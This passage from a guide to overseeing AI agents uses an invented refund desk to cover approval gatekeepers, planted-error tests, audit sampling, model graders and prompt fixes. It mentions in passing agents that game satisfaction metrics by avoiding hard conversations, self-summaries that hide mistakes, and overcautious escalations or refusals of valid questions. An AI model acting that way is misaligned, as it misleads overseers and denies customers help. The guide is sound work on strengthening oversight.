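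Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose their skills when they stop using them. The people supervising the first automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that the next generation would have no such experience. The same could happen at a support desk, where the first gatekeepers would be people who used to handle refunds themselves, but later ones would have seen only the agent's proposals.

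She found a deeper problem. When companies use a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies only partly to the support desk, where a person can compare an order with a refund in three minutes, and much more to an agent that weighs thousands of records before it acts.

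### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A company can also design an approval process that gives the approver almost no chance of finding an error. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a process at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged the pairs that did not match Cigna's list. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed off on the rejections.

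Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the time allowed for an approval at the invented support desk, the same claims would have taken 15,000 hours. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files, and one recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had cleared.

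Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so appeals were likely to reveal few of its mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

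Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, it says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected diagnosis code. It also says that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that Cigna's doctors have no incentive to reject claims.

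Much of that fairly corrects the idea that a machine was refusing people treatment, but it does not explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. Neither side has published the share of rejections that were wrong, so the case does not show what share of errors the doctors caught.

The dispute is now in court. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed part of a proposed class action to proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, lawyers were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

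### What a gatekeeper needs

The experiments and the Cigna case suggest six conditions for useful approval:

- The evidence has to be beside the request. For the lamp refund, that means the customer's message, the order and the refund policy on the same screen as the proposed amount. The agent's own summary is no substitute, because it may repeat the agent's mistake.
- The gatekeeper has to be competent at the underlying work. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper warns that AI agents in call centres are taking over the simple cases from which junior staff used to learn how to handle the complex ones.
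- There has to be enough time to read the evidence, and no scorecard that rewards speed.
- The gatekeeper needs the authority to refuse without penalty. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in the same article, argues that companies should name the person responsible, and that nobody will stop an action if they expect to be punished for it.
- The volume has to be manageable. At 20 approvals an hour, a gatekeeper reaches the 50th after two and a half hours.
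- The gatekeeper should have no stake in approval. A support manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly is a poor choice.

Someone using a coding agent rarely meets all six. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is trying to get a job done while supervising the agent. Every refusal therefore delays the user's own work.

Meeting the conditions can take little extra staff time. Suppose the gatekeeper in the invented example handles 80 approvals a day, which takes four hours. Two people could handle 40 each in the same total time, and neither would reach the 50th prompt. Nobody has shown that this would keep a refund gatekeeper's catch rate up, but the company could try it and measure the result.

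### Remedies, tested and untested

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than 20 remedies for weak oversight and sort them into six groups: adding friction, choosing which decisions need a person, monitoring the reviewers, training, scheduling, and the design of the job. They mark two as their own proposals: a company could track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

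The other remedies come from earlier research, much of it on older kinds of automation. The paper does not report any experiment of its own on people who approve an agent's actions, so a remedy with a good record elsewhere is still a guess at a support desk. Studies of rare targets do provide tests of a few:

| Remedy | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Planted errors, revealed afterwards | People found more rare targets in laboratory tests, mainly targets like the planted ones |
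| A second reviewer | Some experiments found an improvement and others did not |
| A forced delay before answering | Mixed results; a delay did not remove the effect of rarity |
| Recording one's own answer first | Drawn from research on AI advice; not tested on agent approvals |
| Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation | Plausible from research on fatigue; not tested on agent approvals |
| Doing some of the work without AI | Plausible from research on lost skills; not tested on agent approvals |
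| Tracking requests for more information | New proposal |
| Comparing the agent's style with the reviewer's fatigue | New proposal |

The best evidence for planted errors comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after each one. Students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with almost no increase in false alarms. The extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the resulting change in expectation mattered more than the feedback.

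There are reasons to be cautious about planting errors. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays, so planting oversized refunds would probably do little to help approvers catch wrong account closures. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, another form of planted error, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

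Recording an answer first would suit the support desk. The gatekeeper would read the message and the order, type the refund that seemed right, and only then see the agent's figure. Anyone who had typed $300 would notice a proposal for $600. If this added a minute to each of the 400 approvals, it would cost about $267 a week. A wrong high-risk action costs $400 in the example, so the extra minute would save more than it cost if it raised the catch rate by more than about three percentage points.

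The remedies have drawbacks besides the time they take. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure a company sets as a target may stop measuring what it was meant to. For example, a gatekeeper judged on review time could leave each request open for three minutes without reading it.

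### Why the approval rate proves little

Companies can read an approval rate straight from their logs, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of the gatekeeper. It mixes together how often the agent is wrong and how well the gatekeeper checks. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of correct proposals that the gatekeeper wrongly refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

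A company that knows only the approval rate cannot work out c. The 400 weekly high-risk proposals at the invented support desk, 20 of them wrong, show how misleading the rate can be:

| Invented gatekeeper | Wrong proposals refused | Correct proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses 20 at random | 1 on average | 19 on average | 95% |
| Catches 60% | 12 | 0 | 97% |
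| Catches 13.6% | About 3 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect gatekeeper and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. Similarly, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code could come from careful users and a safe agent, and only the experiment shows that the users probably miss a lot. A change in the rate is also ambiguous, since a rise from 95% to 99% might mean that the agent has improved or that the gatekeeper has stopped reading.

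### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A planted error is a known wrong action, made harmless, that a company puts in front of a reviewer to see whether they stop it. Anthropic's experiment used one for each tester. A company can do the same with its own gatekeepers:

1. Take real cases in which the correct outcome is known, and change the proposal so that it is wrong. The lamp refund becomes $600 again.
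2. Mix these cases into the ordinary queue, with nothing to mark them out.
3. Set the harness to discard the planted action whatever the gatekeeper decides.
4. Record the decision, then tell the gatekeeper that the case was planted and what was wrong with it.

Airports already test baggage screeners with fake threats. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

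Suppose the invented support desk plants 40 errors and the gatekeeper stops 12. The estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. The interval is wide but still supports a decision, because all of it lies above the 15% at which the benefits of approval outweigh the reviewer's time and the delay. Part of it lies below the 20% needed once the company also counts the harm from wrongful refusals. If the company planted 160 errors and the gatekeeper stopped 48, the interval would narrow to about 23% to 38%, which is above both thresholds.

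Reviewing forty planted errors takes two hours and costs $80, not counting the time to prepare them. Planting them all in one week would raise the share of wrong proposals from 5% to nearly 14%, which might make the gatekeeper more alert than usual and inflate the measured catch rate. Planting ten a week for four weeks would keep the share close to 7%.

The choice of errors also affects the result. A $60,000 refund for two lamps would be easy to catch, so using errors like it would inflate the catch rate. It is better to copy mistakes the agent has made, in roughly the same proportions, and to report the catch rate separately for refunds and closures. The company should also count how many correct proposals the gatekeeper refuses, since a gatekeeper who knows about the test could score well by refusing anything doubtful.

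Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Telling gatekeepers in advance that the company plants errors, and revealing each one straight after the decision, should limit this loss of trust and makes the test fairer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a gatekeeper who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If the company uses the results for discipline instead, gatekeepers have a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones.

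### What approval achieves at the invented support desk

In 20 hours a week, a good gatekeeper stops 12 errors, an average of one every hour and 40 minutes. At a 13.6% catch rate, the gatekeeper stops about three, or one every seven hours or so.

If the company spent 500 hours a week reviewing all 10,000 cases, reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate would stop about 29 of the 212 wrong ones, which is more than 17 hours of review for each error caught. They might well do worse, because only 2.1% of the proposals would be wrong, compared with 5% of the high-risk ones. Even with a 60% catch rate, about 85 wrong cases would go out every week.

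With a good gatekeeper on the high-risk actions alone, 200 wrong cases go out each week, all but eight of them routine.

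## How an auditor samples and grades past behaviour

Reading all 9,600 of the invented support desk's weekly routine cases would take an auditor 800 hours. Reading a few hundred is enough to estimate how many of the rest are wrong, if the auditor chooses and grades them properly:

1. Define the population of cases and what counts as an error.
2. Draw a random sample from that population.
3. Add a separate sample of cases that look likely to be wrong.
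4. Grade both samples blind, against a written rubric.
5. Have a second person grade a share of the cases, and measure how well the two agree.
6. Report the error rate with its interval.
7. Pass each failure to a named owner.

### Defining the population and the errors

The population is every case the result is meant to describe, such as all the routine cases the agent handled last week. It should include cases that customers abandoned and cases where the agent crashed.

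The company also has to decide what to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. The audit measures the share of views that went to content breaking the rules, because some bad posts may reach far more people than others. A support desk could count wrong cases or weight each one by the money involved. If mistakes cluster in the larger refunds, errors in 2% of cases could affect 5% of the money.

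Graders also need to know what counts as an error before they start. For example, they need to know whether to mark a case wrong if the agent got the refund right but gave the wrong delivery date. *Eval-driven development* (Girme, Miller and colleagues), an account of practice at Airbnb, recommends naming one person to make the final decision when people disagree about such cases.

### Drawing a random sample

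For the random sample, software picks 300 case numbers from the complete log, giving every case the same chance of being chosen. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq recommends that sampled cases bypass the normal review queue, so reviewers cannot predict which ones will get extra scrutiny.

Suppose the auditor finds six errors in 300 routine cases. Those grades alone show only that between 6 and 9,306 of the 9,600 cases are wrong, since nobody has looked at the other 9,300. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for these bounds. The random draw justifies a much narrower range, because a sample chosen by chance is unlikely to differ greatly from the population. Six errors in 300 is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 410 wrong cases a week.

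| Routine cases sampled | Hours | Errors found at a 2% rate | 95% interval | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 6 | 0.9% to 4.3% | 26% |
| 1,200 | 100 | 24 | 1.3% to 3.0% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 60 | 1.6% to 2.6% | 95% |

Grading four times as many cases roughly halves the width of the interval. The company can spread the grading over several weeks and pool the results, as long as the agent and the mix of cases stay the same.

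An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random routine cases still can't rule out an error rate near 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that a sample of this size contains no errors. A 1% error rate would mean 96 wrong cases a week.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases would happen about ten times a week at the support desk, but a sample of 300 would probably miss it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of language models. Sampling their output directly, with the same number of labels as the method under test, produced no examples of most of the target failures.

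Detecting a change takes more cases than measuring a rate. The company would need about 2,300 cases from before the change and 2,300 from after it, or nearly eight weeks of audits each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had halved from 2% to 1%. Pinterest uses a model to grade 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and can detect weekly shifts of about 5% to 6.5% in the rate.

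### Adding a targeted sample

The auditor should also read cases where a mistake is more likely or would matter more. At the support desk, these might be complaints, cases with low satisfaction scores, unusual requests and the largest refunds issued without approval. Reading 60 of them takes another five hours and will probably turn up more failures than the 300 random cases.

The targeted sample can't provide the overall error rate. If 24 of the 60 cases are wrong, the company knows that 40% of a suspicious group is wrong, but it still doesn't know how many errors there are among customers who never complained. Complaints are a particularly poor guide to overpayment, because a customer who receives $600 for one cracked lamp has little reason to write in. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar problem at Pinterest, where some users don't report rule-breaking content because they went looking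 for it. Across Pinterest's policy areas, the measured rate of rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

The number of complaints may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the company adds a "report a problem" button, complaints might double while the error rate stays the same. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions under manual and automatic approval, described above, also used a targeted sample, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

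### Weighting a stratified sample

An auditor can look harder at risky cases and still get an overall rate by using a stratified sample. The auditor divides the whole population into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by the size of the group:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of the population × error rate found in that group)

Suppose 600 of the 9,600 routine cases are refunds of $50 to $100 on orders with several items, and the auditor samples 150 of these and 150 of the rest:

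| Invented group | Cases | Share of population | Sampled | Wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of $50 to $100, several items | 600 | 6.25% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| All other routine cases | 9,000 | 93.75% | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |

Adding up the errors without weights gives 17 out of 300, or 5.7%, which is far too high because half of the sample came from a small group with a high error rate. Weighting each group's error rate by its actual share of the total gives 6.25% × 10% + 93.75% × 1.3%, or about 1.9%.

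With this design, the auditor learns much more about the small group. A plain random sample of 300 would include only about 19 of these refunds, perhaps two of them errors. With 150 of them, the error rate is 10% and the interval runs from about 6% to 16%. Using the earlier figures of a 60% catch rate, a $60 loss and a $3 cost per approval, approving such refunds in advance would pay for itself if the error rate were above about 8%. The true rate could be on either side of 8%, so the company might audit some more before adding these refunds to the gatekeeper's queue.

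The disadvantage is a slightly less precise overall rate, because only half the sample now comes from 94% of the population. Choi and colleagues measured this loss of precision on a multiple-choice test for AI models. They grouped one model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, compared with 2.46 points when the sample was proportional to group size.

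The same experiment shows that an auditor can safely use an agent's stated confidence to sort answers into groups, as long as the auditor takes a random sample from each group. The models were mostly overconfident, so an auditor who checked only the answers they were unsure of would have missed many confident mistakes. Sampling every group left the estimate almost free of bias.

Meta uses stratified sampling for some kinds of rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. It reports the results as a range, such as 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views. Pinterest instead gives each post its own chance of selection, which rises with the post's views and with a risk score from its safety software. The calculation then corrects for this, so a post that was ten times as likely to be selected as another with the same number of views counts a tenth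 as much. For the same number of labels, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample.

Auditors can rely too heavily on the risk score when choosing a sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it almost three times as wide as under moderate use. Heavy use gave enormous weights to a few low-risk posts that happened to enter the sample.

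### Grading blind, against a written rubric

A rubric turns the definition of an error into questions that two people should answer in the same way. For the support desk, it might ask:

- Did the agent act on the right account and order?
- Did the refund match the items the customer reported and the policy in force that day?
- Was everything the agent told the customer true?
- Did the agent escalate the case if the policy required it?

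The grader marks a case wrong if the answer to any question is "no". The grader then rates the harm separately, so that the report shows the difference between a wrong delivery date and a wrong account closure. Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

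Grading blind means hiding anything that might sway the grader: whether the case came from the random or the targeted sample, which version of the agent handled it, whether a gatekeeper approved it and what other graders decided. The grader should also reach a verdict before reading any later complaint about the case.

Graders seem to agree more on narrow factual questions than on broad judgements. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of clinical chatbots, two people checked whether the chatbot had asked one specific question in each of 60 dialogues, and they agreed every time. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated people's conflict resolution and project management in conversation, and reached only moderate agreement even after several rounds of practice. Those skills are also harder to judge, so the wording of the questions may explain only part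 of the difference.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors grade the same 100 routine cases and each marks two as wrong, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the grades and on none of the errors. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

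A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because each auditor passes nearly everything, the two would agree on about 96.1% of grades by chance, so their kappa is about −0.02. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a real case in which two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure but had a kappa of −0.01, because almost every conversation was good.

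A low kappa in such a sample may therefore reflect only a few disagreements about a few errors. Having a second person grade 30 of the 300 random cases would not show whether graders agree about errors, since on average fewer than one of the 30 would contain an error. It is better to pick cases for second grading that include a good share of suspected errors, and to report how many of the errors found by either grader were found by both. Grading 30 such cases a second time would bring the week's auditing to 32.5 hours and $1,300.

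Two graders can also miss the same error. If auditors catch only 80% of the wrong cases and never mark a correct one as wrong, they will measure a true error rate of 2.5% as 2%. The company can estimate the share they miss by mixing planted errors into the cases they grade, as it does for the gatekeeper.

### Letting a model grade everything first

An AI model can apply the rubric to every case. Pinterest reports that model grading costs less than a tenth as much as human review, with comparable quality. But the model's raw error count can still be badly wrong, especially when errors are rare.

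Suppose a model grader at the support desk flags 80% of wrong cases and 3% of correct ones. If 2% of 9,600 cases are wrong, it flags about 154 wrong cases and 282 correct ones. The raw error rate is then 4.5%, more than double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme example. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of the flagged items break no rules.

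Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction first developed for medical screening. In terms of errors, it is

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the support desk, that is (4.54% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or 2%. The company has to measure the detection and false-alarm rates by comparing the model's grades with human ones. The cases used for this can include extra errors, because the correction stays valid as long as both rates are the same in these cases as in the audited sample.

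The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. If the company used 300 randomly chosen human grades only to correct the model, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. If it ignored the model and counted the errors in those 300 cases, the margin would be about 1.6 points. The correction gives a wider margin because the company can estimate the false-alarm rate from the human grades only to within about two points, which is as large as the error rate it wants to know.

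Published comparisons also found that model graders rarely improved on human grading alone. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other's test answers, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Correcting the grader's results took fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six pairs, even before counting the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. One grader was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit because it accepted too many wrong answers. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model graders beat human-only evaluation at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, though one did on an easier benchmark.

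A better use of the model at the support desk is to sort cases for the human auditors. Suppose they grade 100 of the 436 flagged cases and 200 of the 9,164 unflagged ones. In a typical week, they might find 35 errors among the flagged cases and one among the unflagged. Each graded case represents about 4.4 cases if it was flagged and about 46 if it wasn't, so the weighted estimate is 198 wrong cases, or 2.1%. The work still takes 25 hours, but the auditors see 36 errors instead of the six they would expect in a plain random sample of the same size.

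This estimate depends heavily on the unflagged group. If the auditors found no errors there, the estimate would fall to 1.6%, and if they found two, it would rise to 2.5%. The company shouldn't skip the unflagged cases to save time, because reviewing them is its only way to find out what the model misses.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, measured how closely a model grader agreed with people. Four experts graded a sample of runs without seeing the model's grades. The model's agreement with the experts' majority view ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.73 on the four qualities graded. On one quality, the model agreed with the majority more (0.71) than the experts agreed with each other (0.40), probably because a majority vote smooths out individual differences.

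A model's agreement with human graders on one question is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the same model reached a kappa of 0.85 when judging one kind of violation by coding agents, but about zero on two others, largely because those were rare. Agreement also depends on which human standard is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a model whose grades matched at least one expert's 83% of the time, but the majority's only 51%.

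Girme and colleagues suggest testing a model grader on 50 to 100 expert-labelled cases, including bad examples, and refining its instructions until percentage agreement reaches the high 80s or 90s. The bad examples are essential because a grader that passed every case at the support desk would agree with a perfect auditor 98% of the time. Even a grader that correctly graded 90% of good cases and 90% of bad ones would flag about 1,100 routine cases a week, about 940 of them false alarms. The company should therefore set separate targets for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

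### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs complete logs. For the lamp refund, these would include the customer's message, the order as it stood that day, each tool call with the amounts entered and the result returned, and the prompt and model versions. The agent might summarise its own work as "refunded damaged order in line with policy", which would hide the mistake. Zhu and Cai define a verifiable action as one that somebody can check with evidence from outside the model's own account.

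The logs should cover every step, because an agent can reach the right result by a bad method. An agent that always refunds the whole order will be right when a customer orders one lamp and it arrives cracked, but wrong when the customer orders two and only one is cracked. The Mondaq analysis recommends audits designed to catch right answers reached for the wrong reason.

It also warns that an agent can drift from its purpose without any single action looking wrong. An agent judged on customer satisfaction might learn to avoid difficult conversations instead of solving the problem. Auditors can look for this by comparing patterns across several months of cases, such as how often the agent escalates or refuses.

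The auditor should check outcomes as well as actions. The agent may have entered a $300 refund that the payment system rejected, and only the payment record would show the rejection. The auditor should also look at whether the customer wrote again, reversed a charge or left.

The auditor should not report to the team that builds or runs the agent, since a manager whose targets depend on a low error rate has a reason to dispute each failure. A similar concern applies when a model does the grading, and Girme and colleagues recommend using a different model from the one that produced the work.

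Finally, the auditor needs the power to require a change or stop the agent. The company can decide in advance how many errors will trigger a pause and an investigation. If the usual error rate is 2%, a weekly random sample of 300 will contain 12 or more errors only about one week in 50, so 12 is a reasonable threshold. However, if the error rate doubled to 4%, a single week's audit would have only slightly better than an even chance of reaching that threshold. A separate rule should cover single serious errors, such as closing the wrong person's account.

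### How audits go wrong

An audit can come too late to undo the harm, and it leaves most errors uncorrected because it checks only a sample. A sample of 300 from 9,600 cases will include about six of the 192 wrong ones. Audits therefore can't replace prior approval for actions that are both harmful and irreversible. If the company can undo an action only for a limited time, the audit has to happen within that time. For example, if closed accounts can be recovered for 30 days, a quarterly audit would come too late for most customers.

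Graders' standards can also drift. A person who has read thousands of cases may slowly become more lenient, and a supplier may update the model behind an automatic grader. Either would look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Pinterest keeps to a fixed version of the model where it can, sends a random share of each day's items to people and retests the model on expert-labelled cases, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes as the benchmark for the company's graders. A support desk could do something similar on a small scale by slipping 20 old cases with settled grades into each month's batch.

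A sample can become too easy if auditors drop or replace cases because the log is incomplete, the conversation is very long or nobody on the team reads the customer's language. Suppose they drop 30 of 300 cases and find six errors in the other 270. The error rate for all 300 would be 2% if the dropped cases were all fine and 12% if they were all wrong. The report should state how many cases the auditors could not grade, and the company should find someone who can read them.

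A report may also reach nobody who can act on it. Each failure the auditor finds should go to a named person, with a date for a reply. Turning the failure into a test or a prompt change is the teacher's job. At Pinterest, a large enough shift in the weekly rate alerts the employee on call. The team first grades the same items again and sends the most influential ones to experts, because the apparent change may come from the grader. The experts then decide whether each item shows an unclear policy, a new threat or a mistake by the grader, each of which leads to a different response.

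### Auditing the gatekeeper

An audit can also cover the high-risk actions that a gatekeeper has decided on. The auditor samples both approvals and refusals, sees each proposal as the gatekeeper saw it and grades it without knowing the decision. Comparing the auditor's grades with the gatekeeper's decisions gives an estimate of the gatekeeper's catch rate on the agent's real mistakes, which complements the test with planted errors.

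Suppose the gatekeeper at the support desk receives 1,600 proposals in four weeks and refuses 60. The auditor reads all 60 refusals and finds that 48 were justified. The auditor also reads a random 400 of the 1,540 approvals and finds that eight, or 2%, were wrong, which suggests about 31 wrong approvals in total. The gatekeeper therefore stopped 48 of about 79 wrong proposals, a catch rate of 61%. Because the auditor read only a sample of the approvals, the true rate is uncertain, but it is probably between 44% and 75%.

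This takes about 38 hours, compared with two hours of the gatekeeper's time for 40 planted errors, but the company learns which real mistakes get through and how many correct proposals the gatekeeper refuses. For each wrong approval, it can check how long the gatekeeper spent and whether the order was on the screen. The estimate will be too high if the auditor tends to overlook the same errors as the gatekeeper, so people who approve refunds should not audit them.

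The audit also provides the evidence for moving an action from approval to sampling. The company in the example decided that it would do this for large refunds once it could show that fewer than 1.25% of proposals were wrong. The auditor has to sample from all proposals, including refused ones, because the gatekeeper has already removed some errors from the approved ones. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs about 240 randomly chosen proposals with no errors, 380 with one or 500 with two. An agent with a true error rate of 1% meets the standard but would get through 240 proposals without an error only about 9% of the time. The company should therefore plan for a much larger sample that allows for some errors.

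## Turning corrections and escalations into tests and prompt changes

Suppose an auditor at the invented support desk reads a case in which a customer asked to return an unused kettle 45 days after delivery. The agent accepted the return and refunded $30. That would have been right before 1 September, when the company cut the return window for electrical goods from 60 days to 30 and left it at 60 for everything else. The auditor marks the case wrong and sends it to the teacher.

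In the invented week, 64 of the 192 routine errors have the same cause as this one.

### Recording the correction

A note that reads "wrong refund" gives an engineer very little to work with. A useful record includes what the agent did, what it should have done and why, with enough detail for somebody to run the case again:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Case and date | 48213, 14 October |
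| Versions | Prompt 12, model of 2 August |
| Request | Return an unused kettle, delivered 45 days earlier |
| What the agent did | Accepted the return and refunded $30 |
| What it should have done | Declined, and explained the 30-day window for electrical goods |
| Reason | The agent applied the policy from before 1 September |
| Evidence | Order record; current returns policy |
| Wrong, or a matter of taste? | Wrong |
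| Cause | For the teacher to fill in |
| Owner of the fix | For the teacher to fill in |

The reason field is the one people are most likely to skip. Without it, an engineer might conclude that the agent is too generous with refunds and make it stricter with everyone.

Escalations need one more field for whether the agent should have escalated the case. If a customer mentions a lawyer and the agent hands over the case, the test should require it to do so again. If the agent hands over a simple question about delivery dates, the test should contain the answer the support worker gave. Physicians in Utah's prescription pilot judged 31% of the escalations overcautious, and each of those could have become a test of the second kind.

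### Finding the cause

The same wrong refund could have several causes, and they need different fixes:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent followed an instruction that was wrong or unclear | Rewrite the line |
| Missing knowledge | The agent gets the case right once somebody supplies the correct document | Add or correct the document |
| Tool or other software | The agent entered the right values but the wrong thing happened | Repair the software |
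| Policy | Two experts disagree about the right outcome | Ask the policy's owner to decide |
| Model | The agent keeps failing despite clear instructions and correct facts | Use another model, retrain it or send such cases to a person |

The teacher can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and running the case again. In the kettle case, a line in the prompt gives a 60-day return window for all goods. If the agent still accepts the return after somebody corrects that line, there is another cause, perhaps an old help article the agent also reads. Each test needs several runs, because a model can respond differently to the same message. An agent that still gets the case wrong one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but a 33% chance of passing five in a row.

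The teacher should also find out how common the problem is. Suppose the log contains 200 returns a week that arrive between 31 and 60 days after delivery. The order records don't mark which items are electrical, so the teacher reads a random 50 of these returns and finds 16 wrong refunds. That suggests about 64 wrong refunds a week, with a 95% interval from roughly 40 to 90.

Girme and colleagues give a fictionalised example of this sorting, in which a team reads 100 answers from an assistant for a travel platform's support policies. In 15, the assistant makes up policy details. Another eight are correct but too long, five are refusals of valid questions and three have a broken format. The team reduces the invented details by improving retrieval, the software that finds relevant documents for the model. It checks the format with a few lines of code.

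A real case shows how easily similar complaints can hide separate causes. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for several weeks that it had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes were responsible:

| Change | Introduced | Effect | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | Answers seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
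| Software meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle period, but which cleared it on every turn | 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| Prompt line limiting the length of responses | 16 April | Lower coding quality | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline. None of them altered the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a teacher had responded to the complaints about forgetfulness by adding "remember your earlier steps" to the prompt, the software fault would have remained.

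That fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the engineers' own sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it. Dates and version numbers in each record would help a teacher separate overlapping problems like these.

### Choosing what to change

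The prompt should hold instructions about how the agent behaves, such as matching a refund to the damaged items. The company can change it, or change it back, in minutes.

Facts that change belong in the knowledge base, the documents the agent searches. If the return window appears in the prompt, two help articles and a policy document, somebody has to remember to update all four.

Tool permissions suit rules that have no exceptions. If the order records showed which products were electrical, the refund tool could reject late returns of them regardless of the prompt. That would be the most dependable fix for the kettle problem, but somebody would first have to label every product.

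Retraining the model makes most sense for a fault that appears across many kinds of cases and that no instruction fixes. Retraining takes many examples and can affect every response, and a company that rents its model may not be able to do it. The support desk doesn't need to retrain a model to correct an old number in its prompt.

The quickest repair is to correct the line in the prompt:

| Version | Line in the invented prompt |
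|---|---|
| Before | Accept returns within 60 days of delivery. |
| After | Accept returns of electrical goods within 30 days of delivery, and of all other goods within 60 days. |

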